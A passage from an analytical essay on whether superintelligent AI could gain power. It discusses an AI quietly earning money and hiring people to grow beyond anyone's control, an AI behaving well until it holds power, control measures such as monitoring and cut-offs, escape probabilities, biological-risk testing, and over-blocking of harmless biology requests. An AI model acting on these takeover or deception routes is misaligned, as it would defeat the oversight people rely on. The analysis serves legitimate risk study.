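In the third claim, an AI does useful work, perhaps writing software, and gains control of some of the proceeds. It uses the money to rent computers and hire people, and keeps growing without anyone stopping it. Ordinary people have taken each of these steps, so the claim doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough or exact predictions.

Most of the limits in earlier sections hardly affect this plan. A bug in a program shows up quickly, small advantages add up over many deals, and if one candidate turns down a job, the AI can offer it to another. The AI also doesn't have to be good at everything. A commenter on the forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* suggests that an AI running a company could hire people to do what it couldn't.

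The post uses the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who kept his empire while in prison, to argue that we couldn't keep a superintelligence locked up. Commenters reply that his brother ran the business and that associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. If so, the case is good evidence about how power works but poor evidence about intelligence, because Guzmán relied on money and loyal people outside, which an AI would first have to acquire. Another commenter gives an example closer to the AI's position, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his guards by persuasion and used them to contact a terrorist group.

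How fast such an AI could grow its money depends on its rate of return. Turning $1 million into $1 billion takes 38 years at 20% a year, but just over three years at 20% a month. Returns as high as 20% a month are hard to sustain because the easiest profits run out, as they did for Preseen's forecasting bot.

The strongest limit on this plan is other people. Banks can close accounts, employees can report their boss, and a cloud company can switch off the computers. But this depends on whether people notice and want to act, and those who profit from the AI may prefer to leave it alone.

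Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, doubt that intelligence helps much with long-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, so an AI that ran a company might do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need something else, such as charisma, which would explain the same data. It also thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to keep up with a superintelligence. Either way, the third claim doesn't require a brilliant chief executive, since thousands of copies of a fairly good one might be enough.

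Trials in which AIs run real businesses for months, with their own accounts, would be a good test of the claim. The claim would become less plausible if the businesses kept failing, or if auditors who didn't know which companies an AI controlled could reliably find them.

### When beating humans is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think physical limits are irrelevant because an AI only has to beat humans. Beyond the example of the conquistadors, they say in the online companion to If Anyone Builds It that even small advantages can compound very quickly, and that an AI's would probably be large. Besides being fast, an AI would never need to sleep and could make copies of itself that share what they learn.

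As an extreme example, a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says it should eventually be possible to build an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but nobody would say it had no headroom. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the earlier estimates imply that running this AI on the best possible silicon chips would take more than 150 times all the power humanity now uses. But a single gigawatt of H100s could run about 14,000 such minds at that speed, given the right software.

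This argument is strong when the obstacle is a person, because people make mistakes that a better player can exploit, but much weaker when it is a fact of nature. For example, a molecule doesn't become easier to design because human chemists are slow. The argument therefore supports the third claim much more than the first.

Unlike a lone chess player, the humans would also start with nearly all the world's resources and have AI of their own. The conquistadors, Yudkowsky and Soares's main example, had help that their own planning doesn't explain. Tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Hernán Cortés, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that an AI would look for allies too.

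Anderson and Lawrence argued that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit, because looking further ahead in an unpredictable world takes exponentially more resources. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that this doesn't mean humans are close to them or that an AI would need long to pass us. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we can't rule out a rapid rise in its real-world abilities.

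Part of Sotala's case comes from research on expertise. Experts learn mostly from practice and feedback. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed fields in which experts perform well, such as chess, weather forecasting and accounting, and others in which they perform badly, such as clinical psychology, parole decisions and intelligence analysis. Feedback in the second group tends to be slow or unclear. An AI that could learn from millions of parole cases might do much better than an officer who sees a few hundred. But the records might not contain the information it needs, in which case the officers were already doing nearly as well as possible.

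Sotala's argument shows only that a limit on prediction can be far above us, so we have to look at each field separately. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that forecasting has kept improving, from pundits to superforecasters to teams with software. At each stage, someone could have declared the current best to be the limit. Evolution also never selected people for the kind of accuracy that Brier scores measure. These are good reasons not to assume that we are at the limit, but forecasting could also keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts as it approaches one. The group itself acknowledges that forecasting may have little room left to improve.

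### Withholding power from a capable system

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI from becoming powerful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that people who worry about superintelligence have mostly lost hope of doing this and try instead to give powerful AI the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways to control an AI, such as giving it only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might behave well only until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem.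 Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI to help detect deception.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to approve AI tools, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and says they mostly bypassed their institutions. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. Against a superintelligence, it expects ordinary security to work about as well as a good password works against a national spy agency, and it concludes that the only safe course is to avoid having a superintelligence as an enemy.

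Much of this dispute depends on whether a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 organisations each have a 99.5% chance of keeping their AI under control, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.7%. The likely failure would be disastrous if a single escaped AI could take over, but bearable if the others could contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want power and resources spread widely, so that no single failure is catastrophic. The third claim is the hardest case for them, because people give the AI power in exchange for money or useful work, rather than trying to withhold it.

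Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its makers' intentions) a "speculative" risk. They mean that the uncertainty is epistemic: the true risk may be zero, and research could establish whether it is, as when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and later measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project answers that nuclear war, their example of a non-speculative risk, is hardly better understood, and that people dismissed COVID as speculative in early 2020. Classifying the uncertainty doesn't settle how careful we should be before it is resolved.

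### Biological risk

Companies already withhold some abilities from users, and biology is the clearest case. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic bases these decisions partly on tests.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2.

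In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

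Tests can underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full abilities. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's verdict on that model, but estimates that in one task human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It also notes that only three experts judged the help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of these risks. Small samples can also miss a danger. If a model would give decisive help to one team in five, a test with three teams would miss this 51% of the time, and a test with ten teams would miss it 11% of the time.

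Tests can also overestimate the danger. A plan that impresses graders may fail in the laboratory, and AI made no clear difference to practical work in the trial with novices. Excessive caution also blocks harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% for this reason.

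The actual risk depends on safeguards and users as well as on the model. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts after finding that the filters had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. No test of the model's knowledge could have revealed that. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The incident suggests that the worry about users is not hypothetical, but it doesn't show how much the model would have helped the scientists.

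### Two common errors

An AI doesn't have to be omnipotent to be dangerous, though people often assume it does. Smallpox has no intelligence, and it killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* responds to someone who argued that life would go on as usual because a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything very strange. The post cites feats by ordinary humans, such as an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. A commenter replies that surrendering was probably in the robbers' own interest, so the case is consistent with a fairly low limit on persuasion. But an AI under that limit could still do a great deal of harm.

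People make a milder version of this error when they refute one story of catastrophe and conclude that we are safe. If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 40%. Ruling out one route would reduce that only to about 37%. Better monitoring could reduce it much more if every route required the AI to go unnoticed.

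The opposite error is to assume that a superintelligence could do whatever the scenario requires because it is smarter than us. People usually make this error when someone points out an obstacle and they reply that a superintelligence would find a way. Perhaps it would, but the same reply could defend claims we know are false, such as that a superintelligence could read a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the encrypted text alone. Anyone who gives this reply should be able to name something a superintelligence couldn't do and explain why the obstacle in their scenario is different.
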